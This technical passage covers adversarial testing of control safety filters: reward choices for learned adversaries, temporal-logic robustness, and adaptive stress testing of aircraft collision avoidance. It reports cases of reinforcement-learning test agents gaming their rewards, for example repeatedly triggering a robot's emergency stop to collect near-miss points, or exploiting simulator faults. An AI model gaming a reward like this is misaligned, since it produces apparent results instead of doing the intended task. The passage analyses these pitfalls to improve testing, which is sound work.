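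The other drawback is that $V$ contains no information about the filter under test. It is computed as if the controller will act perfectly from the next step on. In the example of the filter with half torque on the left, $V$ is symmetric, so a lean of 30 degrees counts as equally safe on either side. When the pendulum is at rest at that angle, the derivative of $V$ with respect to speed is zero, so the formula gives no direction for the push, although an outward push would topple a pendulum leaning left.

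Solving for $W$ instead avoids both problems, and on a grid it takes no more computation than solving for $V$. Oh and colleagues did this for the pendulum. For each of three filters, they computed the executed action at every grid point, held it fixed, and calculated the best-response disturbance numerically. They then started 20 trajectories near the edge of each filter's own safe set. None failed, including those run with the heuristic barrier, which has no guarantee under the control limit. Up to the grid's resolution, no stronger attack exists from those starting states, a result that a learned adversary could not establish. Twenty starts are still few, though, and a map of $W$ would have covered every starting state on the grid.

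The size of the grid limits the method. With 30 points per dimension, a two-dimensional grid needs 900 points, a four-dimensional grid needs 810,000, and a six-dimensional grid needs 729 million. Six dimensions is about the most the numerical tools can handle, and is the limit Hu and colleagues give for the toolbox they used. Nguyen and colleagues consider twelve dimensions the minimum for an accurate model of drone flight, which would need $5 \times 10^{17}$ points. Any memory in the filter adds more dimensions. The gradient formula also requires the equations of motion, which a black-box simulator does not provide.

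A tester can compromise between the two methods, as Hu and colleagues do for a twelve-dimensional quadrotor. They compute the value function on a reduced model, which keeps only the states that matter for the task, and apply the resulting disturbances to the full simulation. A crash in the full simulation is a real failure, even though the disturbance was computed on a simpler model. But that disturbance is the worst one only for the simpler model, and it will miss weaknesses in whatever that model leaves out.

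A tester has little reason to train an adversary for a system with known equations and at most four dimensions. At five or six dimensions, the choice depends on how much computing power and time the tester has. For the 36-dimensional quadruped, only the learned adversary can attack the whole system. Its attack may be much weaker than the best response, so the damage it does is a lower bound on the worst damage an admissible disturbance could do.

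## Turning constraint violations into a reward

How much damage an adversary learns to do depends on its reward. At step 6 of the training loop, the program computes a reward from each new state, and the adversary maximises the total whether or not this makes the system fail. A tester can compute the reward from the safety margin $g$ in several ways, which differ in which episode they rank as the worst.

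### Four scores for one episode

Let $g_1,\dots,g_T$ be the safety margins at the $T$ steps of an episode. Four simple rewards are

$$R_{\text{any}} = \mathbf 1\big[\min_t g_t<0\big],\qquad R_{\text{count}}=\sum_t \mathbf 1[g_t<0],\qquad R_{\text{sum}}=-\sum_t g_t,\qquad R_{\min}=-\min_t g_t,$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The any-violation reward pays 1 if the system fails at all, and the step count pays 1 for every step in the failure set. The summed margin depends on the whole episode, the smallest margin only on its worst moment.

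Take three episodes of four steps each, in which the simulation runs on after a violation.

| Episode | Margins | Any violation | Violating steps | Negated sum | Negated minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, 0.05, −0.02, 0.2 | 1 | 1 | −0.53 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0 | 0 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| C | 0.2, −0.01, −0.01, −0.01 | 1 | 3 | −0.17 | 0.01 |

The any-violation reward is the same for A and C. The step count is highest for C, which has the longest violation, and the smallest-margin reward is highest for A, which has the deepest. Either choice can be right, depending on whether depth or duration causes the harm. The summed margin reward is highest for B, which never fails, because the large margins at the start of A and C lower their rewards and their violations are too small to offset this.

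A working filter also tends to produce episodes like Episode B. A control barrier function slows the system as it approaches the boundary, so a controller under attack may spend a long time at a small positive margin. An adversary trained on the summed reward can therefore learn to keep the system near the boundary without causing a violation.

If the simulation stops at the first violation, the step count becomes identical to the any-violation reward, and C's summed reward becomes −0.19. Episode B loses another 0.01 with every further step, so C overtakes it once the time limit is 20 steps or more, which makes the ranking depend on an arbitrary time limit. The smallest margin measures only how far the first bad step exceeded the constraint. A tester who wants to rank failures by depth has to let the simulation continue after the first violation.

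Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) encountered the problem with sums when they tested a filtered robot in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*. The robot is a simulated factory vehicle that follows a predictive controller. A laser scanner overrides the controller and stops the vehicle when it detects an obstacle within a set radius (1.25 or 2 metres). A reinforcement-learning agent controls a simulated worker's walking speed and turning rate. The risk score is between 100 and 200 in a collision, $e^{-d}$ at distance $d$ from a moving vehicle, and zero near a stationary one.

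When the agent received this score at every step, it often learned to walk up to the robot, trigger the emergency stop, step away so that the robot restarted, and repeat this until time ran out. At 1.25 metres each step scores 0.29, so about 350 such steps add up to the score for the mildest collision. Huck and colleagues added a rule that ended the episode if the worker lingered in the scanner field without a collision, but this only reduced the problem. They then gave no reward until the last step, when the agent received the highest risk score of the episode. Near misses no longer added up, and the behaviour disappeared. Average computing time also fell in all nine test configurations, by 19 to 61 per cent. The tests covered one robot with three random seeds per configuration, but the reward formula explains why the behaviour arose and why the final change removed it.

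A driving simulation without a filter shows a similar effect. In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024), the agent controls a car in front of a self-driving car. It earns the inverse of the distance between them at every step and a million points for a collision. On a left-turn route, the agent learned to close the gap without colliding and caused fewer collisions than random actions did. Collisions there were too rare for it to learn what led to them, so the million points made no difference. On a right-turn route, the same reward worked well because closing the gap led to crashes.

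### Sparse rewards behind a filter

The any-violation reward cannot mislead in this way because it rewards only failure. But it is sparse, with a value of zero at almost every step, and a filter makes it sparser.

Suppose random disturbances make the task policy fail in 1 episode out of 20, and the filter prevents 99 per cent of these failures. The filtered controller then fails in 1 episode out of 2,000. An adversary that starts with random actions has a 61 per cent chance of completing its first 1,000 episodes without causing a violation. Without the filter, it would have caused about 50. If all 1,000 returns are zero, they do not show which pushes were better, so the critic learns a value of zero for every state and the actor gets no signal for improving. The tester also cannot tell whether the adversary has failed to learn or the filter is exact, because an exact filter would produce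 the same returns.

The factory vehicle gives some evidence that a filter makes the search harder. Huck and colleagues sorted collisions into types by features such as direction and speed. Without the scanner there were eight types, and every method, even random sampling, found all eight from every starting position. With the scanner there were nine, and no method found more than eight in any configuration, while some found only five.

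A reward based on the margin lets the adversary learn before its first violation, since an episode that came within 1 centimetre of an obstacle scores higher than one that stayed 30 centimetres away. The filter weakens this signal too, because if it compensates equally well for a weak push and a strong push, both end at the same small margin. Starting episodes close to the boundary, as Oh and colleagues did in their pendulum test, also helps because the adversary then needs fewer correct choices to reach its first violation.

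### A recursion for the smallest margin

The smallest margin gives early feedback and does not reward loitering, but it is not a sum, and ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards. Giving it as a single reward at the end of the episode formally solves this. However, the agent then has to learn which of perhaps several hundred earlier actions led to the reward, and the size of the reward depends on a past margin that the current state may not include.

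The alternative is to replace the sum in the learning rule. The best-response value $W$ has a recursion in which the value of a state is the smaller of its own margin and the value of the worst state that can follow. A critic cannot safely learn from this equation as it stands, because it can have many solutions. For a robot at rest with a margin of 0.3 that no admissible push can move, the recursion reduces to $W=\min\{0.3,\,W\}$, which every number up to 0.3 satisfies. If the network starts at −5, the equation does not correct it, and the adversary will keep steering towards a harmless state because the critic predicts a severe violation there.

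A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 removes the false solutions:

$$W(x)=(1-\gamma)\,g(x)+\gamma\,\min\Big\{g(x),\ \min_{d\in\mathcal D}W\big(f(x,\kappa(x),d)\big)\Big\}.$$

For the robot at rest, 0.3 is now the only solution. In general, the equation is a contraction. If two guesses for $W$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in any state, after one application of the right-hand side they differ by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$, because taking a minimum never enlarges a difference. Repeated updates therefore converge to the same answer from any starting guess. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for a fixed pair of controller and disturbance policies, and the argument still holds with the adversary's minimum over $d$.

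The adversary's critic $Q(x,d)$ is trained towards the same discounted target as the safety critic of Oh and colleagues, but it no longer takes the frozen controller's action as an input. If the episode ends in failure at the next state $x'$, the target is $g(x')$. The actor learns to choose disturbances with a low $Q$. *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2023) uses the two-player form of this target to train a controller and a disturbance together, after a first stage in which the disturbance attacks a fixed controller.

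Rao and colleagues interpret $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. The expected length is then $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is 10 for $\gamma=0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma=0.99$, and failures beyond that horizon have little effect on the value. For the three episodes, working backwards from the last step with $\gamma=0.9$ gives starting values of 0.018 for A, 0.010 for B and 0.011 for C. All three look safe, and the adversary would choose B because it has the lowest value. With $\gamma=0.99$ the values are −0.016, 0.010 and −0.008, and A is again the best attack.

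A high discount factor gives a more accurate value but slower convergence. After a hundred updates, 37 per cent of the initial error remains at $\gamma = 0.99$, and almost none at 0.9. A common compromise is to raise $\gamma$ during training. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticises some discounted formulations for obtaining the contraction by changing what the value means, and proposes an operator that preserves the boundary between safe and unsafe states. The distortion from discounting does less harm in a test than in a filter, because the tester can check every episode against the undiscounted margins, but it can still misdirect the search.

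Another weakness is that each update carries information about a failure back by only one step. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by taking the worst margin over a recorded stretch of random length, 100 steps on average at its main setting, before falling back on the critic's estimate. The update uses that estimate only with a probability that declines with the length of the stretch, which keeps the update a contraction. On simulated and real humanoid robots, the method estimated margins more accurately than one-step updates did. However, Chen and colleagues evaluated fixed policies. An adversary changes as it learns, so an old recorded stretch contains pushes that it would no longer choose, and long stretches may train it on the value of its earlier policy instead of its current one.

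Another option is to keep the ordinary sum of rewards and enlarge the state. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) develops this approach for many objectives that are not sums. For the smallest margin, the adversary observes the lowest margin so far and, whenever it sets a new low, earns a reward equal to the drop. If the lowest margin is initially set to 0.3, the rewards in episode A are 0, 0.25, 0.07 and 0, for a total of 0.32. Episode C totals 0.31 and episode B totals 0.29, so the totals rank the episodes correctly, and any standard algorithm can maximize them.

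This approach also works better when the controller or the simulator is random. Suppose the present margin is 0 and the future minimum is equally likely to be −1 or +1. The smallest margin is then −1 or 0, which averages to −0.5. Rao and colleagues' recursion takes the smaller of the present margin and the average future value, so it gives $\min\{0,0\}=0$ and misses the possible violation. The version with memory takes the minimum in each outcome before averaging, so it gives −0.5.

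### Requirements written in temporal logic

A safety margin describes what must never happen at any moment, but some requirements concern the order and timing of events. For instance, a robot that comes within 0.5 metres of a person might have to slow to 0.2 metres per second within one second. Temporal logic is a formal language for such rules, and its robustness measure converts a rule into a number that is positive when an episode satisfies the rule and negative when the episode breaks it. "Always" becomes a minimum over time, "eventually" a maximum over time, "or" a maximum, and "not" a change of sign. With clearance $d_t$ and speed $v_t$, the rule about slowing down becomes

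$$\rho=\min_t\ \max\Big\{d_t-0.5,\ \max_{t\le s\le t+1}\,(0.2-v_s)\Big\},$$

because "if near, then slow" means the same as "not near, or slow". For the plain requirement that $g$ must never be negative, robustness is the smallest margin, so $R_{\min}$ is its negation.

The formula compares metres with metres per second. Changing the units doesn't affect the sign of $\rho$, but it can change which episode has the lowest value and therefore what the adversary tries to do. An ordinary margin can have the same problem. In the car simulation of Hsu and colleagues, $g$ is the smallest of a heading margin in radians and two distances in metres. A tester should scale each term so that equal numbers represent roughly equal danger.

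Wang, Nair and Althoff (2020), in *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, use robustness to produce opponents for training driving controllers. They argue that some rules, such as the ban on overtaking on the right except in congested traffic, are easy to write in logic but hard to write as a hand-made reward. They trained a braking assistant and an adaptive cruise control to follow another car on a simulated motorway, with the specification that the controlled car must never collide or reverse. The controllers first trained for 200,000 steps without an opponent. A search program then repeatedly looked for starting conditions and accelerations of the leading car that made robustness as low as possible, and training continued on what it found.

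The search used the cross-entropy method, which samples many candidates, keeps those with the lowest robustness, fits a probability distribution to them, and samples again. For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained other controllers, some against a reinforcement-learning adversary and some without an adversary. They used ten random seeds for each method and tested the controllers on 28,037 scenarios with recorded driving from real cars.

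| Training opponent | Collisions, braking assistant | Collisions, cruise control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.59% | 0.24% |
| Reinforcement-learning adversary | 2.70% | 0.17% |
| Robustness-guided search | 0.015% | 0% |

For the braking assistant, the difference is about 757 collisions versus 4. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the learned adversary's tendency to seek scenarios that give the controller a low reward, which are not necessarily dangerous. That may be true of the cruise control, whose reward also penalised slow driving, but it cannot explain the braking result. The braking controller lost a point only for a collision or for reversing, so its adversary had exactly the any-violation reward. The sparsity of that reward is the more likely cause.

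The experiment does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the two opponents also differed in their search method and in whether they could choose the initial gap between the cars. It used no safety filter, and the percentages measure how well the retrained controllers drive, not how many failures each opponent found.

Akazaki, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do give a robustness reward to a reinforcement-learning agent. They start from a smooth approximation of the minimum,

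$$\min_t g_t\ \approx\ -\frac1k\log\sum_t e^{-k g_t},$$

which becomes more accurate as $k$ grows. Since the logarithm only rescales the result, the agent can maximise the sum inside it, and Akazaki and colleagues pay $e^{-\rho_t}-1$ at each step, where $\rho_t$ is the robustness at that step.

This works only if the margins have a suitable scale. For the three episodes as given, the reward totals −0.47 for A, −0.04 for B and −0.15 for C, so it ranks B highest even though B never fails, just as the summed margin does. If the margins are in metres, converting them to centimetres gives C the highest score. Multiplying them by 200 instead gives A the highest score.

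The tests used a model of a car's automatic transmission, again without a filter, and the agent controlled the throttle and brake. Each method had 20 attempts of up to 200 simulations to break each of nine rules. For a limit on the car's speed, one of the two learning algorithms succeeded in every attempt and the other in 65 per cent, while simulated annealing and the cross-entropy method never succeeded. For a rule about how long the transmission must stay in first gear, the cross-entropy method did best, with 85 per cent against 75 and 10. Akazaki and colleagues suspect that learning works less well when a rule contains only discrete quantities. A gear is either engaged or not, so robustness doesn't change as the agent gets closer to a violation, and the reward is as sparse as before.

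*A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2017) trains controllers to satisfy a rule, and reports that smoothed robustness speeds up learning considerably while providing similar guarantees. The approximation above is safe for training controllers because it never exceeds the true minimum, so a positive value proves that the episode satisfied the rule. It can mislead an adversary, however, because a negative value does not prove a violation. With $k=100$, episode B gets −0.004 although its margin never drops below 0.01. An adversary that optimises the smoothed score will report such episodes as failures unless the tester recomputes the exact minimum.

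### Rewards taken from the filter's own signals

A filter computes several numbers at every step that could serve as rewards: the value of its barrier or safety critic, the size of its correction to the task action, and the slack by which it falls short of its own constraint. These rewards are dense and require no extra computation. However, they reflect the filter's own estimate of the danger, and the test is meant to find where that estimate is wrong.

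**Barrier value.** If a barrier is too pessimistic, the adversary collects reward for reaching harmless states. The heuristic pendulum barrier is an extreme case. It gives $h=-18.4$ to a pendulum passing through upright at 2.2 radians per second, even though full control can still recover from 3.0. A pendulum that just reaches the failure angle with no speed left has $h=-16.5$. An adversary rewarded with $-h$ therefore earns more for the recoverable swing than for the failure.

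If the barrier is too optimistic, the adversary has little incentive to visit the states that matter most. Hsu and colleagues compared a learned critic with a numerical solution for a simulated car with five state variables, and found a false-safe rate of 1.4 per cent and a false-unsafe rate of 20.4 per cent. A filter that relied on the sign of the critic's output kept the car safe in only 94 per cent of test episodes under the worst-case disturbance. The 6 per cent failure rate is higher than the false-safe rate, probably because a switching filter lets the car travel up to the boundary, where such errors matter. A small safety threshold of 0.05 removed the failures in this test, though Hsu and colleagues note that it needs manual tuning.

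An adversary that uses $-h$ only as its reward still trains its own critic on simulated episodes, so it can learn that an apparently safe state leads to a collapse three steps later, provided that $h$ is negative once the failure has happened. The quadruped adversary of Oh and colleagues learned to minimise the filter's critic instead, which gave it less chance to correct its mistakes. The outcome of the attack never entered its training objective, so if the filter's critic did not register the danger of some kind of push, training gave the adversary no incentive to try it.

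**Correction size.** A large correction often shows that the filter is working. In the earlier example, with the pendulum leaning 50 degrees, the filter replaced weak braking, $u=-5$, with full braking, $u=-20$, and kept the system safe. The squared correction is 225. If a faulty filter let the weak braking pass, the correction would be zero and the pendulum would fall. An adversary with this reward therefore learns to provoke successful interventions and gains nothing by finding cases where the filter fails to intervene. In one of the collisions that Huck and colleagues show, the worker reaches the robot through a gap between two scanner fields. A reward for triggering the scanner would steer the search away from that gap.

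**Slack** is more informative, because it is positive only when no available action satisfies the constraint. It would guide an adversary well towards states where the filter's optimisation becomes infeasible. But in the escape-rate example, with a required rate of 0.3, the slack was 0.03 in a state from which full braking would still have stopped the pendulum. With a required rate of 0.1, the slack stayed at zero until the pendulum fell.

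A tester can use these signals as hints without letting them define success. The method is potential-based shaping, which adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(x_{t+1})-\Phi(x_t)$$

to the true reward at each step, with $\Phi=-h$ for example. If $\Phi$ counts as zero at the end of the episode, the discounted extra terms cancel except for $-\Phi(x_0)$, which the adversary cannot influence if the tester chooses the starting state. Loitering near the boundary therefore earns nothing, and the best attack remains the same as without the hints. A wrong barrier can still slow the search down. The any-violation reward suits this method because it is a sum, and only the true margin should decide whether an episode counts as a failure.

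### Failures that tell the tester nothing

Even a reward that pays only for real violations leaves an adversary some easy ways to earn it.

**Unavoidable failures.** A worker who walks into a parked robot causes a collision that no controller could have prevented. Huck and colleagues exclude this case from their definition of a failure, along with collisions in which the worker runs into the moving robot from behind. The reward should apply the same exclusions as the final count, or the adversary will spend its training on attacks that the tester then discards. The exclusions should also be narrow, because a rule that ignores every collision with a stationary robot would hide cases where the robot arguably made a mistake by stopping in the middle of an escape route. Some testers also add a reward term for the likelihood of the disturbances, to discourage attacks that are possible but extremely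 improbable.

**Trivial starting states.** If a pendulum starts at 50 degrees and is moving outward at 1 radian per second, it will fall whatever the adversary does. An adversary that can choose the starting state will go straight to such cases, and one that cannot will still receive reward it did nothing to earn, which makes learning harder. The remedy is to start only from states where safety is possible. Wang and colleagues require an initial gap of at least

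$$s_{\text{safe}}=\frac{v_f^2-v_l^2}{2a_{\max}}+v_f\,\delta,$$

where $v_f$ and $v_l$ are the speeds of the following and the leading car, $a_{\max}$ is the hardest braking available to both (10 metres per second squared), and $\delta$ is a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. At 30 and 20 metres per second the gap has to be at least 34 metres.

More complicated systems have no such formula. Hsu and colleagues chose 395 starting states from which their learned fallback policy stayed safe under the worst disturbance, while the task policy on its own failed. The filter therefore had to intervene from every start, and every failure was avoidable. But the learned fallback policy fails from 10.4 per cent of the truly safe states, although the optimal controller does not. A test that begins only where the fallback policy succeeds misses these real weaknesses of the filter.

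**Simulator faults.** A simulator may let two bodies overlap and then throw them apart with enormous force. The adversary earns as much reward for a fall caused this way as for any other. Huck and colleagues name simulator simplifications and bugs as a possible cause of reward hacking, although the case they observed came from the reward. A tester can replay each failure with a shorter time step and, where possible, in a second simulator. If the failure disappears, the fault needs fixing before training resumes, because the adversary will otherwise keep exploiting it.

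The program that detects failures can also be wrong. Giamattei and colleagues repeated an earlier study in which a learning agent had clearly beaten random testing. They found that the random tests had relied only on computed distances, while the learning agent's runs also used the simulator's collision sensors. In most of the collisions registered by the sensors, the computed distance was close to zero but still positive, so the distance check missed them. When random testing also used the sensors, its violations on the straight route rose from 1.7 per run to 6.2, compared with 6.15 for the learning agent. If the margin stays positive during a collision, an adversary that caused the collision would also get no reward for it. The margin, the reward and the final count should therefore all use the same definition of failure, and the tester should check it on known collisions before training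 begins.

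## Searching for likely failures: adaptive stress testing

An adversary rewarded only for causing violations earns as much for using a gust that blows once in a thousand years as for one that blows every week. For many systems this makes its task too easy. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment. No driver could avoid that collision, so an adversary with enough freedom can always cause one. Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most probable way a system can fail. The method dates from 2015 and was first used to test software that keeps aircraft from colliding.

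### The most probable path to failure

The tester needs a disturbance model $p(d\mid x)$, which gives the probability of each disturbance $d$ in state $x$ and may come from recorded data or expert judgement. If the disturbances at different steps are independent given the state, the probability of a whole sequence is a product, and the problem is

$$\max_{d_0,\dots,d_{T-1}}\ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(d_t\mid x_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_T\in\mathcal F,$$

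where $\mathcal F$ is the failure set and $T$ the step at which the episode ends.

A test of a safety filter must also set $p$ to zero outside the disturbance set $\mathcal D$. Otherwise, the most probable failure may include a force outside $\mathcal D$, because a Gaussian model of the wind gives even very large forces some probability.

Lee and colleagues take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum of rewards, and replace the constraint with a final payment:

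$$r_t=\begin{cases}\log p(d_t\mid x_t) & \text{before the end},\\ R_E & \text{if the episode ends in failure},\\ -m & \text{if it ends without failure}.\end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus and $m$ is the miss distance, for example the closest approach of two aircraft. Rewards are not discounted. The miss distance guides the adversary before it finds its first failure. Every failure earns the same bonus regardless of severity, so the adversary ranks failures only by likelihood.

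Suppose a robot has to withstand four steps of wind. At each step, the probability is 0.90 for no push, 0.09 for a light push and 0.01 for a strong push. The bonus is 10.

| Wind | Smallest margin | Probability | Log-likelihood | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two calm steps, two strong pushes | −0.10 | 0.00008 | −9.42 | 0.58 |
| Three light pushes, one calm step | −0.02 | 0.00066 | −7.33 | 2.67 |
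| Four calm steps | 0.30 | 0.66 | −0.42 | −0.72 |

An adversary rewarded only for the smallest margin would choose the two strong pushes. The likelihood term makes it choose the three light ones, which are eight times more probable. The bonus has to be large because, with a bonus of zero, the calm episode would score higher than either failure, and the adversary would learn to leave the robot alone. The light pushes score higher than calm weather only if the bonus exceeds 6.6. When So and colleagues trained an adversary to cause failure with the least effort, they guarded against a similar problem by keeping its choice of disturbances random during training, so that it would not settle too early on doing nothing.

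Finding the most likely failure is closely related to finding the one that takes the least effort. If the disturbances are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the log-likelihood is $-\sum_t d_t^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant for each step. Among episodes of equal length, the most probable failure is therefore the one with the smallest sum of squared forces.

The constant causes a problem when episodes differ in length. A continuous disturbance has a probability density, whose value depends on the unit of measurement. If the standard deviation is 1 newton, a step without disturbance gets a reward of −0.92 when force is measured in newtons and +1.38 when it is measured in tens of newtons. Changing the unit therefore turns a penalty for long episodes into a reward for them.

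*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) uses a reward without this defect, $-\log(1+M)$, where $M$ measures how many standard deviations the disturbance lies from its expected value. A disturbance equal to its expected value gets a reward of zero, whatever the unit of measurement. But the formula can rank a less probable failure above a more probable one. Four disturbances of one standard deviation are about 12 times more probable than a single disturbance of three, with disturbances at the other steps equal to their expected values. Yet the four small disturbances get a total reward of −2.77, lower than the −1.39 for the large one.

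Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, note that the most probable failure sets an upper bound on the likelihood of every other failure. This bound applies to single paths, not to the total probability of failing. In the wind example, the three light pushes can come in four orders. If all four topple the robot, their combined probability is 0.0026, four times that of the most probable path. The bound also holds only if the search has found the true maximum, and Koren and colleagues warn that the search may stop at a local one. They add that the method needs accurate models of everyone and everything in the scenario.

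### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace the existing collision-avoidance system, TCAS. Both systems track nearby aircraft and advise pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The researchers defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

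The prototype was a compiled program with internal memory that the adversary could not observe. Lee and colleagues solved this by letting the adversary choose the seed of the simulator's random-number generator at each step. The seed determines which random manoeuvre the simulator draws. Replaying a list of seeds reproduces exactly the same situation, so the list can represent the hidden state.

The adversary chose seeds by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the sequences tried so far. At a point $s$ in the tree it picks the seed $a$ with the highest value of

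$$Q(s,a)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,a)}},$$

where $Q$ is the estimated return, $N$ counts visits and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours seeds that the search has seldom tried. A limit on new seeds forces it to revisit old ones, so that the estimates improve. After 2,000 simulations the search has tried about 320 seeds for the first step. Beyond the edge of the tree, the simulation continues with random seeds. The search produces no reusable policy and starts afresh for every encounter.

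The main experiment used 100 encounters between two aircraft, with starting states from a statistical model of US radar data. Each search ran 2,000 simulations of up to 50 steps. The adversary controlled how the pilots flew on their own initiative, but the pilots followed advisories exactly, five seconds after the first and three seconds after each later one. The sensors had no noise. The searches found near-collisions in 18 of the 100 encounters. With three aircraft converging on one point and 1,000 simulations per encounter, they found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters.

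Most of the failures combined several rare events. In some, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay, so a pilot began a climb from below the other aircraft. The search found a more useful failure in encounters with three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and occasionally all three received conflicting messages. The system then told them to hold the same climb rate, and they converged without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this weakness, which suggests that the search found real faults.

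Lee and colleagues also gave tree search and Monte Carlo sampling equal computing time on a laptop, which is a fair comparison because tree search does extra work between simulations. Tree search found more near-collisions as the time increased, and Monte Carlo sampling found none at any time limit they tried. However, both methods started from the same 100 encounters, while ordinary random testing would keep drawing new ones. The paper also cites a random test of a later prototype, with about six million encounters and a near-collision probability of 0.00017. At that rate, 200,000 new encounters, as many as the simulations in the main experiment, would contain about 35 near-collisions. This comparison is rough because the two tests may differ in other settings, but it suggests that tree search helps more with finding a failure from a given start than with finding failures of any kind.

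The results formed part of the certification case for ACAS X, which the standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018. The 2025 review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* still lists adaptive stress testing as a validation method, but notes that such tests give no guarantees because they do not cover every scenario.

### How closely an advisory system resembles a filter

Like a safety filter, ACAS X has a monitor and an intervention. When it detects no conflict, pilots fly as they like, just as a filter passes a safe action. An advisory such as "do not climb" limits the vertical speed but otherwise leaves the pilot free to choose, much as a barrier condition restricts the permitted actions. The simulated pilots always complied, so the advisories overrode their vertical commands.

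The simulated pilots followed advisories only after a five-second delay, during which an aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute loses 125 feet. That is more than the vertical separation that defines a near-collision. The advisories also controlled only vertical motion, so the adversary could keep turning the aircraft towards each other while the pilots complied. The simulated system therefore resembles a filter with a long delay and control over only some of the actuators. Real pilots may also ignore an advisory, which the study did not model.

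A failure also means something different for ACAS X, which has no proof of safety for a stated disturbance set. Its designers accept a small risk of near-collision to avoid too many unnecessary alerts, so a near-collision may reflect this compromise rather than a mistake. The study shows that the search works on a complex system that intervenes, but the failure rates it reports do not apply to filters that act directly on the controls.

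### Failures that another system avoids

One way to find out whether a failure was avoidable is to run a second system in the same encounter. Differential adaptive stress testing runs two simulators side by side, one with the system under test and one with a baseline, and gives both the same seeds. Let $b$ be the final payment from before, $R_E$ for a failure and $-m$ otherwise. The adversary then maximises

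$$b^{\text{test}}-b^{\text{base}}+\sum_t\big(\log p^{\text{test}}_t+\log p^{\text{base}}_t\big).$$

The adversarial agent receives the highest reward when the tested system fails, the baseline stays far from failure, and both paths are likely. The two simulators draw the same disturbances while the systems behave alike. Once their behaviour diverges, the same seed can produce different disturbances, so the baseline does not always face exactly the same attack.

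Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters with 3,000 simulations each and kept the ten best paths from each, 27,000 in all. A near-collision occurred in 28 paths when ACAS X was under test with TCAS as the baseline, and in 39 when the roles were reversed. Paths from the same encounter are not independent, so it is better to count the encounters they came from, which numbered 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS. If the two systems were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in twenty. This is moderate evidence for ACAS X, though larger random tests also favoured it.

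In one of the 28 paths, an intervention caused the accident. Two aircraft were approaching each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. With TCAS, which issued no advisory, they passed safely. With ACAS X, both pilots received an instruction to level off, but the aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilots could comply. ACAS X then strengthened its advice in the original direction, which brought the aircraft back together.

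The same technique could test whether a safety filter causes this kind of harm, using the task policy alone as the baseline. If only the filtered controller fails on a path, that would suggest the filter's intervention made matters worse.

### Tree search and deep reinforcement learning

Koren and colleagues replaced tree search with a neural network trained by deep reinforcement learning. The system under test was a simulated car, without a safety filter, approaching a pedestrian crossing. The adversary controlled the pedestrians' accelerations and the noise in the car's sensors. The table shows the average number of simulator steps in one tree search, the number for the network, and the reward of the best path from each method. Rewards in brackets exclude the penalty for sensor noise.

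| Pedestrians | Steps, tree search | Steps, network | Reward, tree search | Reward, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 2 m from the lane's centre | 4.9 million | 0.8 million | −131 (−71) | −62 |
| One, 4 m from the lane's centre | 18,500 | 0.8 million | −38 (−15) | −1.7 |
| Two | 16.1 million | 1.0 million | −161 (−104) | −52 |

The network found a path with a higher reward in every scenario. The claim about efficiency is weaker. Koren and colleagues report that the network needed less than 1 per cent of the steps that tree search did, but they multiplied the tree-search averages by 100 to represent the number of runs needed for confidence in the result. Even then, the claim is wrong for the pedestrian at 4 metres, where the figure is 43 per cent. In that scenario, a single tree search reached a collision in about a fortieth of the network's steps. The step counts also have different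 endpoints, since the tree-search count ended at the first collision and the network's count ended when training converged.

The methods also had different information. The network received the pedestrians' relative positions and velocities, whereas tree search had only a record of the seeds it had used. One seed fixes the movements of all pedestrians and all the sensor noise, so the search cannot improve one pedestrian's path without changing everything else. This explains why tree search did worst with two pedestrians. When a simulator does not expose its state, seeds may still be the only option. Later work added other search strategies, including the backward algorithm for simulators that need a lot of computation.

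### Unavoidable and repeated failures

In two of Koren and colleagues' three scenarios, the pedestrian was to blame for the collision. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) identifies this as one of two general faults of the method, which often finds failures that the tested system could not have avoided and keeps finding failures of the same type. Both faults arise because the objective rewards likely failures. A pedestrian walking into a stopped car may be more likely than a car failing to brake, and once the adversary has found a likely failure, small variations on it score almost as well.

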